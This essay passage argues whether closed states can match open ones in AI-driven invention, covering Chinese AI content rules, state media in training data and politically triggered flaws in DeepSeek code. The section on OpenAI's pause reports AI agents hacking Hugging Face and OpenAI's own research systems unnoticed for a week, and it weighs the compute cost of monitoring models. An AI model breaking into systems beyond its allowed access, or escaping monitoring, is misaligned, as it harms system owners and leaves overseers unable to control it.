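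Now suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because a larger economy can run more AI workers and do more research. The large economy has a size of 2 and starts out growing by 20% a year, and the small one has a size of 1 and starts at 10%. After four years the large one has reached 10 and the small one about 1.7, so the ratio has gone from two to six. (In the fifth year the formula gives the large economy an infinite output, so it is only an illustration.)

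The United States has over 70% of the world's AI compute, so it would be the obvious candidate. A closed state would first need to obtain most of the chips. But the example assumes that the smaller economy learns nothing from the larger one, whereas new methods have so far spread between countries within months. It also assumes that a country can grow on its own, but factories, mines and power stations take longer to build than software, and China does more manufacturing than any other country.

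The United States depends on other countries to help make its chips. Anthropic credits the American lead partly to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which manufacture the processors, much of the memory and the lithography machines. If those countries came to fear being left behind, they could slow the United States for several years by restricting exports, as Washington now does to China.

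## Political limits on AI research

A closed state with enough chips and a good model must still let the model investigate freely and use the results. The sixth premise is that it will do so. It might instead keep some facts out of the training data, train the model to avoid certain subjects, or ignore what the model finds. China is the best place to study how much such limits hinder research, because it has published detailed rules on what AI may write and its models are good enough to compare with American ones.

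### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic rules. Companies that offer generative AI must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. If a service could shape public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from.

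The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore use ten thousand AI researchers to design batteries without giving them any political training, such as training to give the official answer about Taiwan. China's data security laws would still apply.

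The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, explains how to test a public model. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to gender discrimination and leaked trade secrets. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all these risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, puts the limit on wrongful refusals at 5% and adds that 611 services had registered by November 2025.

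The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any separate filtering, so a company can't comply just by filtering what an unrestricted model produces. It has to change the model itself, and anyone who downloads that model gets the changes too.

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities enforce all this. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards closely. DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard, so they probably considered it tolerable.

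### Filtered training data

Before collecting text from a source such as a website, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. This also excludes the source's acceptable pages, which may include excellent material on subjects such as chemistry.

Article 2 would let a company train a separate, unfiltered model for its own research, but the company would have to pay for the long first stage of training twice. It could leave out the later training that teaches a model what to refuse at little cost. Internal research systems will therefore probably be trained on the same filtered data as the public model, even if they aren't trained to refuse the same requests.

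Censorship also shapes text before any AI company collects it. According to *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023), censorship and propaganda make text from autocracies more uniform, which affects AI built in democracies, while data from democracies help autocracies build AI for repression. IGCC's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* gives the example of encyclopedias. China bans Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition has 1.3 million entries, while the government-backed Baidu Baike has more than 27 million.

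Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues (2026) later measured how much state media ends up in training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, they compared a large public collection of web text with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Of the collection's Chinese-language documents, 1.64% shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers can't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

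The team then gave Llama 2, an American open model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a model trained on more might change less.

This is good evidence that state media affects what models write about politics, but weak evidence that it affects what they write about chemistry. Waight and colleagues gave football and the weather as examples of subjects that the Chinese state hardly controls, and state control of most engineering is closer to that level than to its control of politics.

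Models built in democracies have the same problem. In a comparison of 37 countries, commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison can't prove that state media was the cause, but the experiment with Llama 2 makes that explanation more plausible. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models reproduce state-media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. Models that an open society trains on the world's text are still affected by other governments' censorship, even on political subjects.

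### Distortions in technical work

Political training would do more damage to invention if it made a model worse at ordinary engineering. The best-known evidence that it can is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1 by running the downloaded model directly. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. The descriptions were irrelevant to the code the tasks required.

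19% of R1's programs had security flaws when the prompt didn't describe who the program was for, compared with 27.2% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program.

The Tibetan result is less striking as a count, with about 68 flawed programs out of 250 instead of 48. Luck could produce one gap of that size among 120 comparisons, but CrowdStrike found significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and luck is a poor explanation for a pattern that follows Chinese political taboos so closely. Another AI model graded the programs, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

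The cause is unknown. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which made its work worse whenever those names appeared. If so, the effect could also harm the Chinese government, which builds railways and power stations in Tibet and needs software to control them.

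Most research prompts contain no such names. To see how far political training spreads, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Kimi K2.5's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order soon turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese material replaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. But the models gave clear answers about geography, education and most economic and technological subjects.

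The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude scored the answers, each model got each question only once in each language, and the questions went through a reseller whose suppliers may add their own instructions. The companies still differed on the ten worst topics, where Kimi went from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin, while Alibaba's Qwen stayed at about 14% in both. All four companies operate under the same law, so they seem to have considerable freedom in how they comply with it.

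*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports a similar pattern on 145 political questions. Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers, but the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions.

The American government has tested the politics of Chinese models as well as their technical ability. The AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for V3.1, the newest of the three, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

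The agency's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that American AI "dominates", so it had some interest in finding faults. Its later test of another Chinese model is more useful here, because the results don't all flatter the United States. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Kimi agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese. That was about as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. Both did well on technical tests by the standards of late 2025:

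| Model | Mathematics (SMT 2025) | Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Hacking (Cybench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93.1 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 87.6 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.2 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 46.9 |

Heavy censorship evidently doesn't stop a model from being good at mathematics. Kimi beat GPT-5 in one of the contests, and both Chinese models beat Opus 4 on all the mathematics and science tests. They were much weaker at hacking, which political training is unlikely to explain. Content rules might account for some of the Chinese models' lag, which NIST also puts at eight months, but China's shortage of chips is a much more obvious cause.

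A state can also give trusted researchers a version of a model without the political training. This is easy for a government whose own companies make the models, because they can keep a copy from before that training. It is harder for governments that rely on foreign models. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. A Gulf monarchy that downloaded one would inherit Beijing's taboos and might add its own. It could reduce the problem by writing its prompts in English, since the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in English agreed with only 7% of the official talking points.

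The known distortions seem to be only a minor problem for research on mathematics, chips and materials, because that work seldom involves politically sensitive subjects such as Falun Gong.

### Findings that rulers don't want

An unfiltered model can still be useless to a government that feeds it false data or ignores its output. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI may reinforce autocrats' mistakes. People in an autocracy falsify the most politically important data, and machine learning doesn't correct this, so rulers may mistake a model's repetition of their own errors for independent confirmation. In the Crooked Timber post *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell describes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and recommends Eddie Yang's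 work, which tests a similar idea with quantitative data.

The problem Yang studied appears first in censorship. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the state has fewer examples from which its AI can learn to recognise dissent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This example concerns policing rather than invention, but AI can lose training data in the same way wherever people are afraid to report a bad result.

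Officials at every level have reasons to falsify statistics. According to *Juking the Stats*, a study of economic data in China, central governments use statistics to judge local officials because proper audits are expensive, and the officials know they are judged this way. Rulers may also prefer to keep accurate figures from the public. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) cites evidence that publishing credible economic data can help people under autocratic governments organise mass protests.

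Suppose an agriculture ministry promotes a new variety of rice that is no better than the old one. Officials whose careers depend on its success overstate its harvests by 10%. An AI system with records from 100 districts might estimate the benefit at 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 10,000 districts, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, and the ministry would be more confident in a false result. The system might discover the fraud by checking how much rice reached the mills, but it would need access to the mills' accounts, and someone in the ministry would have to want it to check.

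The rice example comes from plant breeding, so the danger extends beyond the social sciences. It depends on whether somebody powerful has staked their reputation on the answer. Such stakes are rare in mathematics, and in chips or materials a physical test usually exposes a failure eventually. Even in those fields, a minister's favourite project could keep its funding for years after the engineers stop believing it will work.

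Economics, public health and social science are harder for a closed state because their findings often show how well the government has performed. If an AI system finds that an epidemic started a month before the official date, the finding also shows that someone concealed the outbreak. A ruler could let a few trusted officials see such results in secret, but doctors can't act on a warning they aren't allowed to read. There would also be few people who could tell those officials when the AI system was wrong.

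A state may lose inventions by ignoring what its AI systems find, but nobody seems to have counted such losses. The evidence for this danger comes mainly from older examples, such as Soviet genetics, and from studies of falsified statistics. I still expect ignored findings to do more harm than censored training data, because a government can remove a model's political training in an afternoon without becoming more willing to hear bad news.

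### OpenAI's pause

Open societies restrict AI research too. In the summer of 2026, safety worries interrupted work at OpenAI, one of the leading companies. Its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of it for a week. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

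In mid-August OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". No one has yet traced such a direct loss of AI research to Chinese content rules.

On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing power fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

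Researchers had evidently found other uses for most of the chips. The restriction may still have reduced the value of the research by more than 2%, because an experiment on an older model can be less useful than the one it replaces. But the episode suggests that a closed state that banned AI research on unemployment could use the chips for chemistry instead, and might invent nearly as much as before while learning nothing about unemployment.

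Monitoring is a more lasting limit on research. OpenAI estimates that watching its models for dangerous behaviour takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. With a fixed stock of chips, this leaves about 17% less compute for the work itself. A closed state could do more research by skipping the monitoring, at least until its own AI agents broke into an important system.

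No law forced OpenAI to delay the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company told the White House about the delay voluntarily. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company while others carried on could make the world less safe. Other limits come from the public, as when voters reject data centres. Democracies may well accept more restrictions of this kind than governments that don't need public consent.

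### Two states with the same chips

Two states could have the same number of chips, the same unfiltered AI models and equally good laboratories, but differ in who controls the chips. In one, an open state, they belong to companies and universities that compete with one another. In the other, a single government can overrule everyone who uses them. This difference hardly matters in mathematics and routine AI research, because proof checkers and trial runs give the same results in both states.

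Suppose each government has spent $10 billion on a new kind of battery that will wear out after two years. An AI system in either state could discover this if somebody asked. In the open state, the company that makes the battery may prefer not to ask, or may hide the answer. But a rival company has the same AI model and a strong reason to use it, and a university chemist can publish the result without the government's permission.

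The chemist in the closed state has the same model but also has to think about what happens to people who embarrass the ministry, so the safest choice is to study something else. If the chemist does run the test, the director of the institute, who also has a career to protect, may not pass on the result. The government might then spend another five years building factories for a battery that doesn't last.

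Even with equal computing power, the two states still differ in who chooses the research questions and who may dispute the answers. Polanyi cared most about the choice of questions, and Popper about criticism. A closed state can allow researchers a great deal of freedom to do both in fields that don't threaten it, as China does. But it can't easily promise that this freedom will last, because a subject may suddenly become politically sensitive when a minister adopts a project or a factory poisons a river.

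*The Tri-Polar Compute Manifold* (2026), a theoretical model of competition between major powers, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, coercion damages the feedback that a state needs to stay at the technological frontier, and great size only partly makes up for the damage. An open state keeps an advantage only if it doesn't damage its own feedback. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but the condition is sensible. If a few companies own nearly all the chips and keep their findings secret, or if officials punish scientists for unwelcome results, the open state loses part of what distinguished it from the closed one.

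The advantage might be small if we count only the number of inventions. If political interference ruined a tenth of the closed state's research, and output rose in proportion to computing power, 11% more chips would restore the total. But the extra inventions would come from the permitted subjects, so the state would still be making the bad battery, even though its AI system could have found the fault from the start.
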